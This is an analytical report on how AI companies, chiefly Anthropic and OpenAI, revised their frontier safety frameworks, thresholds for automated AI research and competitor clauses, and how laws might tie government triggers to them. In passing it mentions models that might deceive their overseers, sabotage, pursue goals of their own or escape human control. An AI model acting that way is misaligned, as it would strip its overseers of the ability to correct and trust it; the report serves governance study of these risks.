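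Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They compared three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception for careless competitors, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise openly. They preferred the last option, but thought Anthropic could have promised more in return, such as minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals. They also worried that other companies would cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding any transparency.

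If version 2.2 had been Anthropic's compliance framework, California's SB 53 would have allowed this change. Anthropic published the new text and its reasons on the same day, and its explanation was far longer than the law requires. Still, the new text requires a company to do much less about its future models than the old text did. Karnofsky didn't claim that voluntary promises could solve this. He wrote that "We can't leave this up to the companies" was also true when discussing what message the change would send to regulators.

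### Smaller revisions since February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In version 3.1, on April 2, it redefined the threshold for automated AI research and stated more clearly that it could pause even when the policy didn't require it to. Five days later, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview.

Version 3.2, dated April 29, is the clearest tightening in the record. It lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and it requires the company to brief the Trust regularly. The power to approve reviewers may matter more than the power to request a review, because a company that picks its own reviewers can pick friendly ones.

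On May 26, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers can't tell from that explanation whether the threshold went up or down, but it might still count as a justification under SB 53.

Version 3.4, on July 8, contained five changes that pointed in different directions:

- Anthropic revised the AI research threshold again.
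- It now had to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance had received them. Anthropic cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. This loosened the policy, since fewer people inside could now check the full report.
- A Risk Report could describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication. This also loosened the policy, though Anthropic argued that it would make the reports more thorough.
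- Anthropic had to disclose, at a high level, when it redacted a public report. This tightened the policy, but the previous report had already met the new rule.
- Several outside reviewers could divide a report between them, so long as at least one of them saw each part. Anthropic called this a clarification.

Labeling the whole version as either looser or tighter would hide most of these changes. A law that treats loosening and tightening differently would have to classify each clause separately.

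Some of Anthropic's goals now change without a new version of the policy. In February it set a goal of building an internal system that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met that goal on October 6, ahead of a January 2027 target, and removed it from the Roadmap on October 19. The updates page keeps the original wording and the date, so outsiders can see what the company promised. It also lists goals that the company has "meaningfully modified", which would include a goal it had made easier.

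### A pause without a promise

On November 30, 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by six weeks or more to improve security and alignment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). He said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company had also held back the general release of some new models because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

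This supports Karnofsky's view that Anthropic could give up the promise and still slow down when it saw a reason to. It is also some evidence against his fear that pausing alone would badly hurt the company, since its shares rose about 7% when the market opened. But six weeks is far shorter than the pause he had in mind, which would last perhaps years, and one morning's share price is weak evidence of how much a long pause would hurt the company.

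The delay also shows what Anthropic gave up. Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it isn't "satisfied" with its progress by January, so the company decides what counts as enough progress, and it hasn't promised to keep waiting if it falls short. Under the old policy, an outsider could at least have asked whether the safeguards for a stated threshold were in place. Amodei wrote in the same essay that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but nothing in the policy obliges it to do so.

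### OpenAI rewrites its framework

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework on December 18, 2023, calling it a beta and "a living document". It rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower after safeguards, and could keep developing it only if it scored high or lower.

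Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced that scheme on April 15, 2025. It tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It drops the low and medium levels. A model that reaches "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Staff write a report on the safeguards, an internal advisory group reviews it, and the company's leaders decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

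OpenAI presented the new version of its framework as clearer and, in part, stricter. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised a sharper focus on the most important risks and "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficiently minimising them. The next day it released two new models, o3 and o4-mini, and assessed them under the new text.

Version 2 loosened some parts of the framework but not others. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's first reaction, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to the risk that models used internally might act against the company's wishes. But it also found that version 2 generally didn't specify how confident OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, and concluded that the framework wasn't much of a commitment. The old scores also left plenty of room for judgment, since OpenAI's staff decided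 what counted as medium. Even so, outsiders can more easily check a rule against releasing any model that scores "high" than a requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk.

OpenAI loosened its framework more clearly when it removed persuasion. Its own reports had rated several leading models medium for persuasion, one level below the score that would have blocked their release. The company said it would address persuasion through its usage policies and other means. Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to respond to many kinds of AI persuasion, but objected that relying on such a response made no sense for the old framework's highest level, which described persuasion too powerful for any such response to handle. He also thought a company should track risks long before they become problems, since that is the purpose of a preparedness framework.

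OpenAI's list of changes also did not mention that it had narrowed its testing requirements. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that the new text no longer called for testing fine-tuned versions of a model (versions given further training for a particular use) unless OpenAI planned to release the model's weights.

OpenAI kept using the Preparedness Framework in 2026. In May OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to meet new legal requirements and described the older framework as its foundation. In August the company applied the framework to Astra, a model it had not yet released, and concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this conclusion the next day.

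This is evidence that a company will sometimes declare that it has reached a threshold, even when doing so is burdensome. It also means that if OpenAI now loosens its rules for Critical cyber capabilities, it will do so with a particular model in mind, which wasn't true in April 2025.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework since publishing the first version in May 2024. Version 2, in February 2025, recommended a level of security for each threshold and set out an approach to models that might deceive the people overseeing them. Version 3, in September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. It also extended the company's safety reviews to some large internal uses of models.

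Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Both companies presented their changes as better ways to focus on severe harm. At least one of them was probably wrong about how serious this risk is, but neither change looks dishonest. A regulator may therefore find it hard to tell whether a company is honestly correcting its framework or changing it for convenience.

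Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, covering cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. In April 2026 it introduced a successor, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, alongside its Muse Spark model, and added the risk of losing control of an AI system. Covering another risk tightens a framework, but a company that replaces the whole document can also change many other duties, and readers have to compare the two texts to find those changes.

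The problem at xAI, the company behind the Grok models, was instead an overdue revision. In February 2025 it published a draft framework that covered only models not yet in development, and said it would publish a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline, released Grok 4 in July, and published the finished framework in August. Leaving a framework unfinished lets a company avoid firm commitments without having to loosen any. In California, SB 53 now closes most of that gap by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

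### Keeping count

Anthropic's changelog lists eight revisions to its framework between the first version and July 2026, five of them between February 24 and July 8, 2026. The pace rose partly because the company began publishing small edits separately instead of saving them for a larger revision. That makes each change easier to see, so a higher count isn't necessarily a bad sign.

Anthropic has also made the changes easier to find. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section listing what has changed in the policy since the last report. By May 2026 the company's website offered marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for versions 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which include the two big rewrites where readers would most need one. A marked-up comparison of two completely different texts would be hard to read, so a table matching each old duty to its replacement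 would help more.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, also runs an AI Safety Watchtower that logs edits to companies' published policies, including some that the companies didn't announce. A raw count of these edits doesn't show how much each one matters, because a corrected typo counts the same as the removal of a promise to pause. METR's comparison of frameworks covers what they contain at a given time, so it is better for comparing companies than for following one company's changes.

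The table sorts the main revisions by their effect on what the company has to do. Where observers disagree, it says so.

| Date | Revision | Effect | A nearby release |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 15, 2024 | Anthropic 2.0: longer test interval, looser methods, new reports | Mostly loosening | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7 days later |
| February 4, 2025 | Google DeepMind 2: recommended security levels, deceptive models | Mostly tightening | Experimental Gemini 2.0 Pro, 1 day later |
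| March 31, 2025 | Anthropic 2.1: new weapons threshold, no duty to define the next level's tests | Both | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5 weeks earlier |
| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI 2: new levels, persuasion removed, safeguards reports | Disputed; loosening on persuasion | o3 and o4-mini, 1 day later |
| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic 2.2: more insiders excluded | Loosening | Claude Opus 4, 8 days later |
| September 22, 2025 | Google DeepMind 3: manipulation added, more internal reviews | Mostly tightening | Gemini 3 Pro, 8 weeks later |
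| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic 3.0: promise to pause removed, Risk Reports and Roadmap added | Loosening on safeguards, tightening on disclosure | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7 days earlier |
| April 2, 2026 | Anthropic 3.1: AI research threshold redefined | Disputed | Claude Mythos Preview, 5 days later |
| April 29, 2026 | Anthropic 3.2: more power for the Trust | Tightening | Claude Opus 4.7, 13 days earlier |

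### Timing and motive

Several of these revisions came just before a major release. Two of Anthropic's three revisions in 2024 and 2025 took effect in the eight days before a new model's release. The company was releasing a major model about every 16 weeks, so a random date had roughly a one in fourteen chance of falling in such a window. Coincidence is therefore a poor explanation for both, though three revisions are too few to support much of a conclusion. The 2026 dates are even weaker evidence, because by then Anthropic was releasing models so often that almost any revision would have been close to a release.

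A company may have innocent reasons to revise its framework just before a release. Staff preparing a model have to apply every clause, so they find the ones that are vague or don't work. The company may also want to assess the new model under the new text, as OpenAI did with o3, so that the assessment isn't out of date within days. Google DeepMind's second version came out a day before a release too, and it mostly tightened the framework. So the timing alone doesn't show whether a company is trying to escape a duty or fix flaws in the text.

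The reasons for version 3.0 are clearer. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", and Karnofsky explained that the old promises would soon have required a pause he thought unwise. Critics and defenders mostly agree about why the company made the change, but disagree about whether the reason was good enough.

The 2025 insider exclusion is harder to judge. To know whether Anthropic loosened its standard in order to release Claude Opus 4 on time, an outsider would need to know when staff first proposed the edit, whether the company's security met the old standard on May 22, and whether anyone had suggested delaying the model instead. A changelog doesn't contain this information, but emails, drafts and security assessments might. Someone with access to them could compare the release with the framework from both before and after the edit.

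## What happens to a government trigger when the company redefines the threshold?

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI that automates AI research four times since adding it in October 2024. The company wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", which the California report and Amodei's essay say governments should be able to limit. Legislators who need a definition may therefore be tempted to borrow this one. If a law had referred to whatever version was current, each of Anthropic's edits could have changed when the government could act.

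### Five wordings in under two years

Under version 2.0, a model would reach the threshold if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic or cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning much faster growth in effective compute. Anthropic explained that such abilities could lead to "rapid, unpredictable advances" that came faster than it could evaluate them.

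Version 2.1 turned these into two thresholds. The acceleration threshold was met if Anthropic observed or projected roughly 1,000-fold growth in effective compute in one year for the world's most capable model. According to the appendix, that is about two years of growth at the average rate between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated that rate at about 35-fold a year (4.2-fold from more computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements made after the main training run), so two years comes to 35 × 35.

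Anthropic presented the split as a clarification, but it probably also loosened the policy. When the company announced version 2.0, it said the combined threshold might call for ASL-4 security or higher. By version 2.2, a model that could replace a junior researcher needed only ASL-3 security, plus a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own.

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to that easier threshold. On February 10 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the entry-level threshold.

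Version 3.0 dropped the 1,000-fold figure and kept only the test of whether a model could bring about in one year as much AI progress as had taken two years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic called this test a "working operationalization." In its changelog, Anthropic gave no separate reason for the wording.

In April, version 3.1 specified that the test was about the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity. It also changed the baseline from the pace between 2018 and 2024 to "the rate we'd expect in the absence of significant AI contributions". Anthropic's explanations of the edit don't mention the new baseline. The new text also required that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling, and that continuing the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration". Alternatively, the threshold would be met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers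 at a competitive cost.

Version 3.4, in July, added a second baseline. Progress must now be twice as fast as it would be without AI and also twice "the fastest rate of extended progress" that Anthropic has observed without much AI help, over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem "likely to lead" to greater acceleration, where previously this only had to be possible. Anthropic said people had asked about progress that was steady or slowing but still dramatically faster than it would be without AI. It decided such progress shouldn't count, because the trend might simply continue if a slowdown from other causes kept offsetting the help from AI.

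Anything that meets the July test also meets the April test, but the reverse isn't true. The July edit therefore loosened the threshold, even if Anthropic had a good reason for it.

### A worked example

In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3-fold, for 9-fold progress overall. "Double the rate" means two years of progress in one, so it would require 81-fold progress (9 × 9) in a year.

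Suppose a company's progress was 9-fold per year before AI helped much with research. The easy ideas have since run out, so without AI its progress would now be only 3-fold per year. With AI, the company still observes 9-fold progress per year.

Progress is twice as fast as the 3-fold baseline, because 3 × 3 is 9, but no faster than in the past. The speed-up is the logarithm of observed growth divided by the logarithm of baseline growth, which gives 2 for the first comparison and 1 for the second. Version 3.4 requires at least 2 on both, so the company hasn't met the threshold.

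| Version | Test for faster progress | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 2.1 | About 1,000-fold growth in a year | Not met, though the company might meet the entry-level researcher test |
| 3.0, read as pace | Two years of past progress in one year (81-fold) | Not met |
| 3.0, read as productivity | Researchers do two years of work in one | Probably met |
| 3.1 | Double the rate expected without AI (9-fold) | Met, if automation explains the doubling and the trend could accelerate |
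| 3.4 | Double the rate expected without AI (9-fold) and double the fastest past rate (81-fold) | Not met |

The productivity reading is much easier to satisfy because researchers' work is only one input into progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double overall progress. Because progress also depends on computing power, better algorithms would have to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding them takes experiments as well as labour, and in a simple model where the two matter equally, researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast. After several months of faster progress, the remaining ideas would be harder to find, so Cotra put the figure nearer ten. These rough estimates suggest that a trigger based on doubled productivity would take effect long before one based on doubled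 progress.

Anthropic's reason for the July edit is sensible if the threshold is meant only to detect a runaway process. There is no such process in the example, but the company now depends on AI for much of its progress, and the slowdown that hides this dependence may not last. If new hardware or ideas brought the underlying rate back to 9-fold, and AI still doubled the speed, the company would make two 9-fold gains in the same period, or 81-fold progress. A government that wanted time to prepare would probably want to hear about the company while its progress was still 9-fold.

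The baseline without AI is also a guess, since nobody can observe it. If the company put it at 4-fold instead of 3-fold, the speed-up would be about 1.6, too low to meet even the April test. An auditor could check the past rate added in July, but version 3.4 still requires the guess as well. The edit therefore gives the company another way to stay below the threshold without making the original test any easier to verify.

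Anthropic's position this summer partly resembled the example. In its August Risk Report, as Zinner recounts, the company was fairly confident that AI hadn't caused its speed-up in 2025, but thought AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. Under the July wording, that pace might become the new baseline rate that would have to double, if it lasted long enough without much AI help. The report assessed Anthropic's models as of July 15, a week after the new wording took effect. The public record doesn't show whether the April wording would have led to a different answer.

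### Suppose the law required notice

A hypothetical statute requires a developer to notify a state office within 15 days of meeting its own framework's threshold for automated AI research. The developer uses Anthropic's wording and makes the same edits on the same dates. Under a moving reference, it has to notify the office if it reaches a certain point in its research in June, but not if it reaches the same point in August, even though the models, the pace of research and the statute are the same in both months.

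If the threshold were in the company's compliance framework, SB 53 would require the company to publish the edit and justify it. Anthropic's paragraph about steady or slowing progress would easily be enough justification. The office would learn that the definition had changed, but not that the company had been about to meet the old one.

Anthropic once made a similar promise voluntarily. Under version 2.2, it would notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than ASL-2 protections. The governance commitments in version 3.4 don't include that promise.

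The wording of the statute would matter too. When Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, it was looking ahead to future models. A day earlier, in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, it had said that it didn't think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. A law requiring notice when "a model" crosses the threshold might not have applied on November 10, while one requiring notice when the company meets it would have.

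Anthropic could make its determination early because the policy covers a doubling that it will "observe or expect". If a company deleted "or expect" from a policy like this, the government might not hear about a doubling until months later. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and the filing doesn't identify the future models or say how much acceleration the company expects. A useful notice law would have to require those details.

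Giving notice is a small burden, so a company has little reason to edit a threshold to avoid it. It has more reason to edit a threshold that triggers a cap on self-improvement, which could cost it billions. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act as if a model had crossed a threshold when it is obviously dangerous but technically falls short. He thinks companies should need much better reasons than they do now to loosen a rule when a model is about to cross it. A company can make both kinds of exception under a voluntary policy. But if a law relies on the company's text and the company changes or ignores a threshold that a model has crossed, the government loses the power that the threshold would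 have triggered.

### The same trigger at OpenAI

A law that referred to each developer's own threshold would also treat companies differently. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what they had in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

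The company in the example would probably meet the High threshold, which measures help to researchers, because AI is doubling its rate of progress. But if its 2024 pace was also 9-fold a year, it would be far below the Critical threshold for speed. On Anthropic's measure, five times that pace would be 9 to the fifth power, or about 59,000-fold a year, while Anthropic's current test would require 81-fold.

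Legislators would therefore have to choose which of OpenAI's levels to use. High would let the government act on OpenAI well before it could act on Anthropic for the same abilities, while Critical would let it act on OpenAI only much later. Either way, a company that set a low threshold as an early warning would be subject to government action sooner than a rival that set a high one, and this would encourage companies to set high thresholds.

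### Fixed and moving references

American legislatures can generally adopt an outside document as it stands on a particular date. Because they can read that version first, they still choose the rule. Adopting the document along with any future changes is riskier because it lets someone else change the rule later.

Courts are most suspicious of delegated power when the person who holds it is a private party with something to gain. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with miners, set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Court objected that Congress had given power to private people whose interests might conflict with those of the businesses they would regulate. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised scheme in which industry boards proposed prices but a federal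 commission set them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court again accepted a private body's role because the body advised a federal agency that made the final decisions.

A law like SB 53 is probably safe under these cases because each developer writes rules only for itself, and the law makes it keep them. A government trigger is different because the company's text would determine when officials could protect everyone else. If legislators applied one company's definition, as amended, to the whole industry, its rivals could make much the same complaint as the smaller coal producers did.

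State courts disagree about whether a law can adopt future editions of a private organization's document. Pennsylvania required doctors to assess injured workers using the "most recent edition" of a guide published by the American Medical Association. The state's Supreme Court struck this down in *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017) because legislators had put no limits on what the association could write in later editions. New Mexico's Supreme Court had upheld a reference to later editions of the same guide in *Madrid v. St. Joseph Hospital* (1996). It saw the association as an independent expert that wrote the guide for its own purposes, not to control the outcome of workers' claims.

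California's leading case, *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), concerned a proposal to tie firefighters' pay in Alhambra to pay in Los Angeles. The state's Supreme Court allowed it, partly because Los Angeles had its own reasons not to overpay its firefighters. This reasoning works against a trigger based on an AI company's framework. The company has expertise and writes the framework partly for its own purposes, but it benefits if the threshold is hard to meet. In a 1997 case about a foundation run by cotton growers, the Texas Supreme Court listed a private body's financial interest among the factors that count against giving it public power.

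None of these cases involved an AI framework, and a court might decide that they don't apply. The issue might not reach a court until the government tried to use its power. A company facing a shutdown order could then argue that the trigger was invalid because it depended on a private document. Objecting to its own text would be strange, but the argument could at least delay the order.

Legislators should also say whether a reference to a safety policy is fixed or follows later changes to the policy. Under *Palermo v. Stockton Theatres* (1948), California courts normally treat a statute's specific reference to another law as fixed. A court might treat a reference to a named safety policy the same way, but legislators should not rely on that.

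Fixed references avoid most of these legal problems, but they go out of date. When a federal agency incorporates an outside standard into its rules, federal regulations limit the reference to the edition approved at the time. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's rule on forklifts still relied on a 1969 design standard when the agency proposed an update in 2022. After *Protz*, Pennsylvania's legislature named a specific edition and printing of the medical guide, and that printing was already nine years old.

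AI thresholds go out of date quickly. A law that had locked in version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy in March 2025 would still use the 1,000-fold test. It would also depend on whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, a criterion that Anthropic's current policy no longer uses.

### Three ways to keep the trigger still

The simplest remedy is to tie the government trigger to the version of each framework in force on a set date. The company could keep revising its voluntary policy, but the trigger would use that version until legislators changed it. The July edit would then not affect the notice duty.

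But the effect of freezing the text would depend heavily on the date chosen. Between February 24 and July 8, 2026, Anthropic's policy contained three different tests. A law that froze the text on March 1 would have kept the ambiguous wording. A May 1 date would have required notice in the example, and an August 1 date would not. A company that knew the date in advance could loosen its threshold beforehand. Freezing would also preserve the differences between Anthropic and OpenAI, and it would provide no threshold for a company that had no framework on that date. It is best used as a stopgap, with an expiry date so that legislators have to review the text.

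Legislators could instead write the threshold into the law, so that it would be the same for every company and no company could edit it. But a good threshold is hard to write. Anthropic, which has had more practice than any legislature, says its own "has proven difficult to operationalize". If California had copied the April test into a statute, the state would now have a definition that Anthropic thinks covers the wrong cases, and would need a new act to change it.

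This matters less if the trigger only leads to notice. A false alarm then creates only some paperwork, so the threshold can be low and crude. Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or "easier-to-measure" thresholds with less demanding consequences. Its policy already has something close to one, because a Risk Report must cover any internal model the company is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". A law could require notice when a company starts using a model this way. Officials would still have to define "large-scale", but they could check how a company was using its models without having to estimate how fast it would have progressed otherwise.

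A shutdown power or a cap on self-improvement needs a more careful judgment, so a public body could decide whether a company had crossed the threshold. METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to testing this, although METR is a private non-profit and Anthropic gave it access voluntarily. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February Risk Report didn't adequately support the report's conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the company had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that weren't detailed enough.

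METR's later reviews also show why access matters. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company wrote that the true factor plausibly exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. With a 3-fold baseline, that would mean progress of about 8.7-fold, while doubling the rate would require 9-fold. An outsider can tell almost nothing from such a small gap about whether a company has crossed the threshold.

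Experts with good access may still disagree. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to AP's (2026) summary, it found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't by mid-July. Those judgments concern different dates, but they suggest a public body would often have to decide before the evidence was clear.

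A government body would also need powers that METR didn't have. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's reports, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it did so to avoid helping other AI developers, which is a reasonable concern. A government body could keep such evidence confidential and still act on it, if the law let it demand documents and question staff. It would need people who could understand the answers, and it would have to decide within weeks, because the models could change before a slower decision was made.

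Even if the public body is independent, the law has to supply the standard. If the body had to apply the company's definition as amended, it would have reached opposite conclusions about the example in June and August, however good its access. The legal test could be whether AI is speeding up a company's research enough to create a serious risk that people lose control of the AI, with the measurements left to the body. A company would be less certain about when the power applied, and it could challenge a bad decision in court. But in the example, the July edit would then be only an argument that steady progress is safe, and the body could reject it.

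## When do frameworks let a company relax its safeguards because a competitor is riskier?

Anthropic had to edit its policy each time it wanted a different threshold. A company can avoid such edits if its framework already allows weaker safeguards in some situations. A competitor clause allows this by tying a company's safeguards to what rival developers do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have clauses that let them use weaker safeguards if a rival does. Anthropic had one until February 2026, when it also dropped its promise to pause. In its current clauses, Anthropic mostly promises more safety if rivals are careful too.

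When METR first proposed these frameworks in 2023, it suggested an exception of this kind because it worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. Under the exception, which Karnofsky quotes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a company that thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous could keep going, but only after it had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own development was "no longer safe". Few companies would want to announce that, so they would be reluctant to use METR's exception, but the clauses they later adopted are easier to use.

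### What each clause allows

In a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed "a serious risk for the world". It reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. It didn't promise to verify what the other developer was doing or to remain the safer of the two.

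OpenAI has a stricter clause in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. It applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability, or merely develops one, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability, on four conditions:

- It has "rigorously" confirmed that this has happened.
- It judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
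- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

OpenAI may not have to do much to stay more protective than its rival. If the rival has no safeguards, a single filter is enough. OpenAI also doesn't have to show that the safeguard it drops was burdensome, or restore it once the rival improves its own safeguards.

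The same framework also gives OpenAI a less visible way to relax its safeguards. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, partly by weighing the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of other companies' safeguards. OpenAI attached none of the four conditions to this step. The group could find weaker safeguards sufficient because a rival's model was already available, and OpenAI wouldn't have to announce that it had lowered its standard. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it may redact or summarise that reasoning.

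Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a comparison with competitors in its ordinary test for releasing a model. When the company decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. According to the framework, if similar models have few protections, the marginal risk of Google's own release "is likely low". Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to what other systems already cause.

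Google can also accept weaker security than it recommends if it matches the security of similar models. Version 3.1 of its framework, which contains this provision, raised the recommended level of security for misuse risks. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a reviewer at GovAI welcomed the increase. But if the whole industry falls short of the new level, Google can too and still follow its framework.

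Meta's February 2025 framework, since replaced, reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model might therefore stay below that level if attackers could already get the same help elsewhere.

OpenAI and Anthropic avoided this problem in their thresholds for biological weapons by using a fixed baseline. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework used the online resources of 2023. A rival's new model can't raise a threshold defined this way. But the test of Anthropic's safeguards in version 2.2 had no such date. To pass, the safeguards had to keep attackers from getting help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe "relative to other available tools". If those tools included rivals' unprotected models, the test would have become easier to pass whenever a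 rival released one.

### Anthropic's current clauses

Appendix A of version 3.4 lists three situations in which Anthropic promises to do more. These situations mostly involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily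 delay anything.

Anthropic does not promise to delay in the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. It does say it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

Anthropic must explain itself in its next Risk Report if it decides that the industry's systems pose a high risk and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is small. The report must cover how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

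| Clause | How sure the company must be about its rivals | Must it tell the public? | Must it stay safer than the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 (until February 2026) | No stated standard | It must acknowledge the overall risk from AI | No |
| OpenAI 2, adjusting safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI 2, baseline risk | A review of other deployments and public evidence | Only through its general reasoning for a release | No |
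| Google DeepMind 3.1, misuse | No stated standard | No specific duty | No |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, security | No stated standard | No specific duty | No, matching is enough |
| Anthropic 3.4, Risk Reports | No stated standard | Yes, with a comparison of competitors | No |

No company appears to have formally invoked one of these clauses. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation its policy prepares for, in which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI would have to announce any adjustment and doesn't appear to have done so. But OpenAI could rely on its provision on baseline risk, and Google on its provision on misuse, without telling anyone, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that those provisions haven't been used.

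Karnofsky preferred to rewrite Anthropic's policy early rather than keep the old clause until the company needed it. He feared that invoking the clause would teach other developers that commitments "can be scrapped as soon as they're sufficiently inconvenient", and that nobody would be alarmed enough to act.

### The marginal-risk argument in numbers

Suppose releasing a company's model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe without safeguards and a 0.1% chance with them. A rival has already released a system with a 2% chance. The company argues that its safeguards barely matter any more, because the world already faces a larger risk.

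If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.999 × 0.98), or about 2.10%, when the company keeps its safeguards, and 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or 2.98%, when it drops them. Dropping them raises the total risk by about 0.88 percentage points, or about two fifths. The rival's 2% risk barely changes that increase, which is nearly the full 0.9 points that the safeguards had taken off the company's own risk.

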